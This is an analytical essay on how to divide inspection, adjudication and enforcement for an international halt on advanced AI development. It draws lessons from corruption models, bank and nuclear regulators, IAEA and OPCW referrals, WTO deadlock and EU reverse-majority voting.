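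The model is awkward to apply to a halt because the worst accident might leave nobody to investigate it. But there would be smaller failures to examine, such as the theft of an AI model or the discovery of a computing cluster that inspectors had missed for a year. A separate body could also reopen a random sample of closed inspections without waiting for a failure. This check would work as long as inspectors believed that someone else might review their work.

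### More bribes, or cheaper officials

In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) are more pessimistic about divided authority. They argue that weak governments that do not control their agencies suffer very high levels of corruption. When several officials can each demand a bribe, each ignores the business the others lose as a result, as separate toll collectors on the same road would.

If three corrupt officials each control a permit, their bribes add up to more than one corrupt official would ask for. The higher total would hurt a halt by turning honest researchers against it, but it would also help by making it more expensive for a company to buy all three permits for a forbidden run.

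In the model by Persson and colleagues, requiring two bodies to agree protects voters by reducing what politicians can take for themselves. But Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this also makes politicians cheaper to bribe.

The model has a poor majority, a rich minority and a president from the poor group, who wants money but also cares about the poor. Suppose taxes raise $100 million. Without checks on his power, the president keeps, say, $10 million and gives $90 million to the poor. The rich can't gain by bribing him, because he is already doing what he wants, and any bribe large enough to change his mind would cost them more than it saved.

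Now a legislature stops the president from keeping any of the money. The poor receive the full $100 million unless the rich organise a bribe. A president with no other gains from office puts a high value on even a small payment. If he cares enough about money, a bribe of less than $10 million persuades him to give the poor nothing. The poor have to choose between losing $10 million for certain without checks and risking the whole $100 million with them. They are better off without checks if the rich can organise a bribe more than 10 per cent of the time.

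If an honest court stopped three-quarters of the bribes, the poor would be better off with checks unless the rich could organise a bribe more than 40 per cent of the time. Even a court that takes bribes sometimes helps, because the rich then have to pay two people.

Acemoglu and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why voters sometimes strengthen their presidents. New constitutions that increased the president's power won 72 per cent of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, 64 per cent in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 per cent in Bolivia in 2009. A survey of 18 Latin American countries also fits the theory, since poorer people were more willing to see a president close the legislature in countries where the rich seemed to control politics. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't isolate the mechanism, since people may just have liked the president.

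An inspector with a narrow mandate and an ordinary civil servant's salary is vulnerable to bribery in much the same way as the president with checks. A bribe worth twenty years of that salary would be a small expense for an AI company. The director of an all-powerful single authority might be harder to bribe, but only because the director would already have something better than money, such as control over the world's AI. That power would be useful if the director wanted the halt to succeed, but disastrous otherwise.

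### Which assumptions matter

The four models differ partly in whether anyone is in charge of the officials. In the two that favour division, a government wants honest regulators and adjusts their rewards so that honesty is in their interest. Shleifer and Vishny take the opportunity for bribery as given, and their model has no government that responds in this way. Aubert and Laffont argue that leaving out this response can make a single regulator look better than it is.

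A national regulator maintaining a halt could have such a government above it. An international agency would have a council of states above it, and some of the members might be offering the bribes themselves. The members might also refuse to fund generous rewards. Shleifer and Vishny's weak government seems to describe that council better, particularly if the United States and China are barely talking to each other.

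In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, voters can choose whether the president faces checks, but they can't pay politicians extra for honesty. If they could reward honesty generously enough, checks would no longer make the president cheap to bribe. The designers of a halt could therefore divide the power to enforce it and also pay the officials well, with a large pension that they would lose if anyone proved they had taken a bribe.

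But if a forbidden model were worth $10 billion to its developer, no treaty organisation could offer every inspector a reward large enough to compete with a bribe. It would have to make large bribes difficult to pay, by auditing officials' finances for years after they leave and assigning inspectors to sites at random, so that a company wouldn't know whom to bribe. Those measures would help a single authority too.

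### Banks with two supervisors

These ideas are hard to test on real regulators because companies can often choose who regulates them. A risky bank may look for a lenient supervisor, so if the bank fails, nobody can easily tell whether the supervisor made any difference.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by comparing how state and federal supervisors rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two supervisors take turns examining many American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The timetable decides which supervisor comes next, whatever the bank's condition. Both apply the same rules and use the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the worst.

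Federal examiners were much tougher, issuing 62 per cent of the downgrades and 69 per cent of the most serious ones. State examiners issued 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital during federal periods. Some began adjusting their figures in the six months before the federal examiners were due.

The state examiners' leniency may have done harm. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners were more likely to get into severe difficulty later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the ratings was associated with a 40 per cent increase in that likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues treat this result cautiously, because the timetable determines who examines a bank but not how large the gap between its examiners will be.

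The state examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests that they were trying to protect local jobs. Poorly trained and inexperienced staff were also more lenient. Corruption doesn't seem to have been the cause. If examiners had been going easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, states whose examiners often moved to jobs in finance should have been more lenient, but they were tougher. This conclusion is somewhat fragile, since an earlier draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) listed capture by industry among the likely explanations.

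National regulators in a halt would feel the same pressure to protect jobs. If AI companies employed a lot of people in California, a Californian regulator could be lenient in a recession even if nobody bribed it. International inspectors would care less about those jobs, just as the federal examiners cared less about jobs in any one state.

Alternating between two supervisors didn't make the banks safer than keeping the strict one throughout. Before the rotation began, federal examiners had done every examination of these banks. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks in the two years before and after the change with similar banks that had only federal supervisors. Under the rotation, the banks got better ratings and held slightly less capital. The study covers two bodies alternating in one job, so it is weak evidence about separating inspectors from judges. It does suggest that adding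 a lenient body can weaken a strict one.

Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008, shows how this can happen with a single large bank. Its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the banks it oversaw, and Washington Mutual paid up to 15 per cent of them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which would have to cover depositors' losses, was more worried about the bank. A Senate investigation found that the Office had restricted the Corporation's access to the bank's records and kept its examiners out. The Corporation had nothing to gain from Washington Mutual's fees, but its independence was of little use while the Office controlled its access to the bank.

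Amit Seru, who worked on the bank study, sees the same problem in the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic in 2023. In *Fixing the Fracture*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, he argues that the banks' regulators acted too late and then blamed each other. He recommends merging overlapping responsibilities where Congress will allow it and publishing scorecards of each regulator's performance.

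### Two agencies that promoted what they regulated

The United States has twice broken up an agency because it was too close to its industry. Both times, it separated promotion of the industry from regulation, but each new regulator still handled monitoring, adjudication and enforcement.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and make sure the stations were safe. By the early 1970s critics inside and outside the Commission thought it was neglecting safety. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems, engineers who had worked on the Commission's own safety research testified that its rules were inadequate. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, giving research and promotion to a new energy agency and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975 with most of the old regulatory staff.

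Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. A similar problem arose in 2001, when the regulator's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to be checked for cracks. The owner objected, and the regulator let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had largely driven the delay.

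Neither episode proves that the break-up failed, because nobody knows what the old Commission would have done. The new regulator also had an inspector general who was willing to criticise it in public. But after Congress changed the agency's legal duties, its staff took much longer to change their habits.

The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict over offshore oil. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and inspected the rigs. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers, an inspector general reported that staff in its Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and tickets to a football game from the industry. One inspector had inspected one company four times while negotiating for a job there.

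The Interior Department split the agency into three. An office for collecting revenue opened in October 2010, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later. The people who sold leases to oil companies were no longer in charge of safety. But the leasing and safety bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary, who could put pressure on both. A presidential commission had recommended more protection, including a fixed term for the head of the safety agency.

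Later audits found slow progress. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Interior Department was struggling to hire and keep oil and gas specialists, mostly because the industry paid more. In 2016 it found that the safety bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the disaster. In 2017 it reported that the bureau's leaders had started several reforms but hindered them by consulting too few of their staff. These are mainly failures of competence, but they can help the industry as much as capture would, because an inspector who doesn't understand a drilling rig has to rely on the company's engineers to explain it.

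Several institutions that governments might use for a halt have the same mixture of duties. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it the added job of resisting foreign rules that the government considers burdensome for American companies. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the ministry that promotes the country's AI industry. Before either institute could police a halt, its government would have to remove the promotional work and probably replace some of the staff.

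## What happens when one institution blocks the others?

Honest institutions can block each other as effectively as corrupt ones. The 27.1 per cent chance of blocking in the earlier example covers only captured institutions, and leaves out those that have different goals or cannot do their work.

According to George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002), whether disagreement leads to deadlock depends mostly on what each veto player wants and on the rule already in force.

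Suppose a halt lets anyone run up to 100 advanced chips without inspection, and an inspectorate, a tribunal and an enforcement council must all agree to change that limit. The inspectorate would prefer 20 chips, the tribunal 40 and the council 60. Each accepts any number closer than 100 to its own preference. The council's preference is 40 below the current limit, so it accepts anything between 20 and 100. The other two accept that whole range because their preferences are even further below the current limit.

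Tsebelis calls the set of changes that everyone accepts the winset. It shrinks as the council's preference moves away from the inspectorate's.

| Inspectorate wants | Tribunal wants | Council wants | Limits that all three prefer to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 60 | Between 20 and 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 90 | Between 80 and 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 110 | None |

In the last row the limit stays at 100, although no institution wants it there, because the council wants to raise it and the others want to lower it. More generally, let *q* be the current limit. If every institution wants a lower limit, and *m* is the preferred limit closest to *q*, they all accept anything between 2*m* − *q* and *q*. If some want a higher limit and others a lower one, they can't agree on any change.

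The tribunal makes no difference in any row. Its preference lies between the other two, so it would accept any change they both like. A halt could therefore involve several moderate institutions without much extra risk of deadlock, while a council of two hostile states might never agree on anything. Real disputes are more complicated because a tribunal that is moderate about chip limits may have extreme views on medical exemptions.

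The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. In the first row, an inspectorate that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would propose 21 chips, and the council would accept. If the council made the offer, it would propose 60. In the second row, the inspectorate would propose 81 and the council 90, so who proposes matters much less. Tsebelis finds that this happens whenever the winset shrinks.

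Tsebelis doesn't treat deadlock as good or bad in itself, because people who like the current policy will want it to be hard to change. If institutions deadlock over lifting a halt, the prohibition stays in place, but a suspicious cluster will usually keep running while they deadlock over what to do about it.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more people vetoes over AI, so that universities, for example, could stop armed forces from using their research. Those vetoes would block the dangerous activity itself.

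An institution can also block the others without opposing them. A tribunal with too few judges cannot rule, and an inspectorate that can't pay for laboratory work has no evidence to send the tribunal. The accused state can cause a similar failure by destroying evidence or keeping inspectors out.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Nuclear inspections provide the longest record of one institution waiting for another. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. A case against one of them goes through four steps:

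1. Inspectors find a discrepancy, or cannot get into a site, and tell the agency's Director General.
2. The Director General reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.
3. The Board decides by majority vote whether the country has broken its agreement, and reports a breach to the UN Security Council.
4. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision.

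This arrangement divides authority between the inspectors, who monitor, the Board, which adjudicates, and the Council, which enforces. The Board's members are governments, so it is not much like a court.

North Korea tested the arrangement in 1993. It had declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, all from one round of processing. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, laboratory analysis revealed several rounds, and American satellite images showed two camouflaged buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. North Korea said the buildings were military and refused to open them. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, demanded a special inspection, and the agency's Board endorsed the demand on 25 February 1993.

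On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council in the same resolution. The resolution described the report as required by the agency's statute.

The Board had referred the case only 35 days after endorsing the inspection. The Council took another 40 days to respond, and then only invited North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how much plutonium it had made. The United States proposed sanctions in June, and North Korea repeated a warning that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed a deal, more than eighteen months after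 the referral.

North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The deal also postponed the inspection that had started the dispute. Fischer, writing in 1997, expected inspectors to wait at least five years to see the two buildings, and they never saw them. The United States had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as North Korea made no more. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that an enforcer can settle for much less than the monitor and the adjudicator asked for.

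The deal collapsed in 2002. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered its inspectors out five days later. The Board reported the country to the Council again on 12 February 2003. According to RFE/RL (2003), China and Russia feared that even a formal statement would escalate the crisis, so on 9 April the Council's president only told reporters that members were concerned. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

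### Iran's two referrals

In Iran's first case the chain worked, though slowly. The Board found Iran in breach on 24 September 2005 but held back its report while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. It referred the case on 4 February 2006. The Council demanded an end to uranium enrichment that July and imposed sanctions in December. Russia and China kept the sanctions weaker than the United States wanted, but all five permanent members could agree on some. Iran still went on installing centrifuges for years. The sanctions were more useful in bargaining, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief.

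The second case began with uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. The IAEA's Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 urging Iran to explain them. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council and supported the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States.

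Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the Board's finding didn't cause it. But the two governments that most wanted to stop Iran did not wait for the Security Council.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the attacks, it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot check.

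The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that in June 2026 the Board deplored a year without access and again put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. It referred Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it in breach. China and Russia voted against the referral. They also joined Iran in a statement that it had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

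The Council met on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that the referral was widely seen as symbolic, because China and Russia could veto any sanctions. By then a second war, begun in February, had damaged more nuclear sites. In November, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that inspectors had spent the previous quarter at a single undamaged power station.

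| Case | From finding to referral | Council's response, counted from referral | Who acted outside the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Same day | Invitation to comply after 40 days | United States, with a deal after 18 months |
| North Korea, 2003 | Same day | Expression of concern after 56 days, sanctions after 44 months | China, which hosted talks from August 2003 |
| Iran, 2005 | 133 days | Demand after 177 days, sanctions after 322 days | Britain, France and Germany, through negotiations |
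| Iran, 2025 | 454 days | Meeting after 48 days | Israel, with air strikes a day after the finding, then the United States |

Some of these delays were deliberate. The Board had majorities against Iran in 2005 and 2025 but kept the referral in reserve to help the negotiators. Diplomats will always be tempted to do this, and with uranium it can make sense because building an enrichment plant takes years, but a halt on AI development would leave far less time. In the 40 days the Council took to answer the first North Korean referral, the undeclared cluster could exceed the limit for a training run more than three times over.

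The inspectors also suffered for other institutions' decisions. North Korea left the IAEA three days after the Board cut off its technical assistance. In November 2025 the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to cooperate, and Iran responded by cancelling its agreement with the agency on resuming inspections (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A government angry with the Board or the Council can't do much to either, but it can expel the inspectors. Inspectors of AI chips would have the same weakness unless the host state immediately lost something by shutting them out, such as its supply of new chips.

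### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), supervised the removal of Syria's declared stockpile. Chlorine attacks followed, and from 2014 the OPCW had a fact-finding mission that could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to name the culprit.

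In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a separate body, the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Over the next two years its investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent.

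Russia and China blocked enforcement first, vetoing sanctions over the chlorine attacks in February 2017. When the investigators' mandate came up for renewal later that year, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due. It vetoed two more on 16 and 17 November, the second of which would have extended the investigators' work by only thirty days.

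Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples other people had collected. This was a fair criticism of the evidence. But Russia's proposal to extend the investigators' mandate and require them to review their findings won only four votes. The Council's members disagreed about how to fix the investigation, so it ended by default.

In April 2018 another chemical attack killed dozens of people in the town of Douma. Russia vetoed a plan for a new investigative body three days later. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites, before the OPCW's inspectors had reached Douma.

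Britain then took the question of blame to the OPCW's own members, none of whom has a veto. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A new team started work in 2019 and in 2020 blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In 2023 it also blamed the air force for the attack on Douma.

The deadlock in the Security Council had moved adjudication to the monitor, the OPCW. Russia could end an investigation that needed the Council's approval, but not one that the OPCW's members had approved by a two-thirds majority. This fits Tsebelis's theory quite well. He expects officials and judges to become more independent when politicians can't agree on a change, since the same disagreement makes it hard to overrule them.

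One drawback of the move was that a single organisation now collected the evidence, decided what it showed and named the guilty party, even though it used different teams. When two former inspectors disputed its conclusion about Douma, the organisation's head dismissed their objections. He may have been right on the science, but a separate tribunal would have been a better place to settle the dispute. Russia also maintained that only the Security Council could assign blame, and some governments agreed.

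The OPCW could not take over enforcement either. In April 2021 its members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, which was about as far as they could go on their own. President Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

When adjudication was blocked, the OPCW's members could step in because they had a meeting with decision-making powers. Ordinary members of the US–China draft treaty would have no such meeting, so they could not step in if the United States and China disagreed about who had broken the halt.

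### Monitoring sanctions without the Council

A veto also ended the Security Council's monitoring panel on North Korea. From 2009 this panel of up to eight experts investigated breaches of sanctions, such as secret oil deliveries at sea and thefts of cryptocurrency. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution.

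Russia had an obvious motive, because the panel was examining reports that North Korea was selling Russia weapons for the war in Ukraine. In the panel's last days, its experts concluded that a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January was North Korean.

The sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force after the panel closed at the end of April. One country could therefore end the monitoring without lifting the sanctions. A halt would have the same flaw if the ban were permanent but the inspectorate needed a new mandate every year.

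In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and several European states, created a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, including deliveries of at least 100 ballistic missiles and millions of rounds of ammunition. The second, in October 2025, dealt with hacking and estimated that North Korea had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

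The new team can probably see more than the panel could in some areas, because its members have large intelligence services and no longer have to share drafts with Russian and Chinese colleagues. The panel's experts had to agree on their reports, and Russia had sometimes pressed them to change the text. But the panel could write to any government on the Council's authority, and a Malaysian port or a Chinese bank has much less reason to answer a letter from eleven foreign ministries.

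The new team also has less legitimacy than the panel had. When the panel accused a Chinese company, the accusation was hard for Beijing to dismiss because a Chinese expert had signed the report. The new team's eleven members are the United States and ten of its allies. Countries that already distrusted North Korea will believe the team's reports, but Russia and North Korea reject the team as illegal.

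The same dispute now affects UN sanctions on Iran. They returned in September 2025 through "snapback", a rule that restored them unless the Council voted otherwise. Russia and China deny that the sanctions were legally restored. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General proposed members for a panel of experts, but the Council never approved them. The panel therefore had no members for its whole first year, although nobody had voted to abolish it.

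Russia and China also blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026 to prevent a meeting on the sanctions, according to a Russian diplomat quoted in a UN transcript. In June Liberia suggested letting UN staff do the reporting temporarily, according to the UN's summary of the debate. On 17 September eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. They could do this because snapback protected the sanctions from a veto but not the panel meant to monitor them.

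The UN General Assembly must now debate every Security Council veto, and it discussed the one on Iran on 1 October. But it cannot override a veto (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). France has suggested setting up a team like the one for North Korea.

If a veto ended the inspections under a halt on AI, a group of willing states could do rather better than the North Korea team. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and the United States could pool their records of who had bought advanced chips and the machines to make them. They would know roughly how many chips China had imported. But they would have to rely on spies and satellites to learn how China was using those chips, since it would have no duty to let their inspectors into its data centres.

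### Two appeal bodies without enough members

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body shows how a country can disable a court without challenging any of its rulings. Three members must hear each appeal, and every WTO government has to consent to new appointments. The United States accused the body of exceeding its powers and blocked all appointments. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, and that member's term ended the following November. The body was still empty at the end of 2025, and the United States had by then rejected proposals to fill it about ninety times.

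Trade disputes still go first to a panel, whose ruling normally takes effect almost automatically. But if the loser appeals to the empty Appellate Body, the ruling has no legal force until the appeal is over. In December 2022 panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium broke WTO rules. The United States, which had emptied the Appellate Body, appealed. Indonesia had also appealed a few weeks earlier, after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

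A group of governments including the EU and China agreed in 2020 to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators. More than fifty WTO members had joined by 2025. This substitute has more legitimacy than the North Korea team because rivals take part and accept rulings against themselves. Its reach is limited in a different way, since it binds only the governments that join, and the United States and Indonesia have not.

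A domestic court can run out of members too. The US Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission hears appeals from employers whom federal inspectors have cited for dangerous workplaces. An administrative law judge decides each case first, and the Commission, which has three seats, may then review the ruling. Any decision needs the votes of at least two members. The Commission has had fewer than two since April 2023 and none since April 2025.

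In one respect, the Commission works better with no members than with one. A single member can order a review of a judge's ruling but cannot decide the case, which then waits indefinitely. With no members, nobody can order a review, so the ruling becomes final after thirty days and the loser can go to a federal appeals court. When the Senate confirmed one new member, Jonathan Snare, in October 2025, the Commission regained the power to hold up cases but not to decide them.

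Delay generally favors the accused. An employer who contests a citation in good faith does not have to fix the hazard until the case ends, and a country that appeals to the empty Appellate Body can keep its tariffs. Under a halt treaty with the same rule, a company could appeal a shutdown order and keep training its model until new judges were appointed. A safer treaty would keep the chips switched off during the appeal, but an innocent company would then stay shut down until there were judges to hear its case.

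## Which decision rules can prevent deadlock?

A treaty's default rule for whether a suspicious cluster can run until a council acts determines whom a veto helps. If the chips can run in the meantime, a veto protects the accused by blocking a shutdown, but if they must stay off, the same veto keeps them off. Two treaties with the same judges, members and vetoes can therefore treat the same cluster in opposite ways.

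Suppose a council of twelve states must decide whether to shut down an undeclared cluster of 2,000 H100s. One member is an ally of the host state, and another made the complaint.

If nothing happens unless all approve, the ally alone can keep the cluster running past both of the US–China draft's training limits.

If a shutdown goes ahead unless all twelve members object, the accused state's ally can't block it alone. But the other eleven members also can't stop a shutdown based on an invented report, because the reporting state would have to vote against its own complaint.

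Under a temporary order, the chief inspector switches off the chips at once, and the order lapses after, say, fourteen days unless all twelve members confirm it. The ally can still get the chips switched back on by refusing to confirm the order, but inspectors will have had two weeks to examine them. If the chips belong to an honest medical institute, it loses two weeks of work.

A treaty can also set an intermediate threshold. If *r* of a council's *n* members must object to stop an action, the accused needs *r* objections to block it, and the accuser needs *n* − *r* + 1 members who refuse to object to let it proceed. With twelve members and *r* = 9, the accused needs nine members and the accuser needs four.

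### Inspections that need no approval

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within twelve hours, three-quarters of all members of the treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so 31 would have to object. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

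Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their US–China draft on this procedure but reversed the vote, so that an inspection needs the approval of every Council member. Going back to the chemical weapons rule would remove China's veto over inspections in China. But the draft's Council initially has only two members, so if one requested an inspection of the other, neither could vote and nobody could stop a frivolous request. If a few ordinary members joined, they could screen requests. The draft would also limit the damage by capping challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country.

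The chemical weapons rule has had little effect, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years. It is also slow, since the treaty's verification annex gives the inspected state up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. With the twelve hours' notice, the delay could reach five days, and by then the cluster would have done more than four times the permitted further training.

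### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. According to *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse*, all the parties to the old trade agreement, including the loser, had to accept a panel's report. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reversed the rule for the main steps of a case:

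1. A government that thinks another has broken the rules asks for talks. If these fail within 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three people.
2. The WTO's members must set up the panel by the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda, unless they all agree not to.
3. The panel's report takes effect within 60 days unless somebody appeals or all the members agree to reject it. A report on an appeal takes effect within 30 days on the same terms.
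4. If the loser still does not comply after a reasonable period, the winner can ask to retaliate, for example with tariffs. The members must grant permission unless they all agree to refuse.

The winner is one of those members, so blocking a ruling would require the winner to give up its own victory.

Other WTO decisions still need ordinary consensus, including the appointment of appeal judges, so the United States could empty the Appellate Body by blocking appointments. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* describes how, in February 2025, a few members blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce. A government that wanted to obstruct a halt would similarly look for any step that still needed its consent, such as approving a budget or replacing a judge.

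The trade rules have a better solution for choosing panel members. If the two sides can't agree on names within twenty days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose, which takes at most another ten days. The US–China draft currently lets a host state reject proposed inspectors indefinitely. It could use the same rule, with hours in place of days.

Reverse consensus is meant more to prevent obstruction than to speed up decisions. A trade dispute that goes to appeal can take a year, and the loser may get another fifteen months to comply. That delay may be tolerable for a steel tariff but too long for a halt on AI development.

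### Fines that nobody had to pay

European Union countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, and the EU can fine those that use the euro. In November 2003 France and Germany were over the limit, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended moving both closer to sanctions. Adopting the recommendations required a qualified majority of finance ministers, with votes weighted by country. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The recommendations failed, and the ministers suspended both cases. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, but it could not annul the ministers' failure to adopt the recommendations, because that was not a decision.

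During the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU changed how ministers vote on fining countries over their deficits. According to *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* (2014), legislators knew how badly the old system had worked. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), ministers first decide whether a country has failed to take effective action on its deficit. If they decide it has, the Commission has twenty days to recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of the country's GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days.

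The first serious test came in 2016. On 12 July the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action, which legally obliged the Commission to propose fines. Spain's could have been about €2 billion. But the rules also let the Commission recommend cancelling a fine if the country made a reasoned request. On 27 July it recommended cancelling both fines, and the ministers agreed, according to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016).

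Fines for misreporting deficit data need a qualified majority in favour, which makes them harder to adopt than fines for the deficit itself. But no country has yet paid a fine for its deficit, whereas in 2015 the EU fined Spain about €19 million for misreporting. Spain challenged the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Case C‑521/15*) and lost. Misreporting is probably easier to punish because nobody has to argue about whether a recession excuses it.

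Reversing the vote gave the Commission more power over fines, which gave governments more reason to lobby it. When a journalist asked Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker in 2016 why the Commission had been lenient with France, he replied "because it is France". An AI inspectorate whose reports triggered automatic sanctions would face the same pressure before it published them, so it would need more protection from member governments than one whose reports had no automatic effect.

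### Snapback

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore contained a procedure called snapback:

1. Any country that is a participant in the nuclear deal can notify the Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its promises.
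2. The Council then has thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member can veto the resolution in the second step, so Britain, for instance, could restore the sanctions even if the other fourteen members wanted to keep them lifted.

The first attempt to use snapback failed because of a dispute over who could trigger it. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that the country was no longer a participant, and the Council treated the sanctions as still lifted.

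Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China argued that the three countries had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Russia also says that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that this took the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

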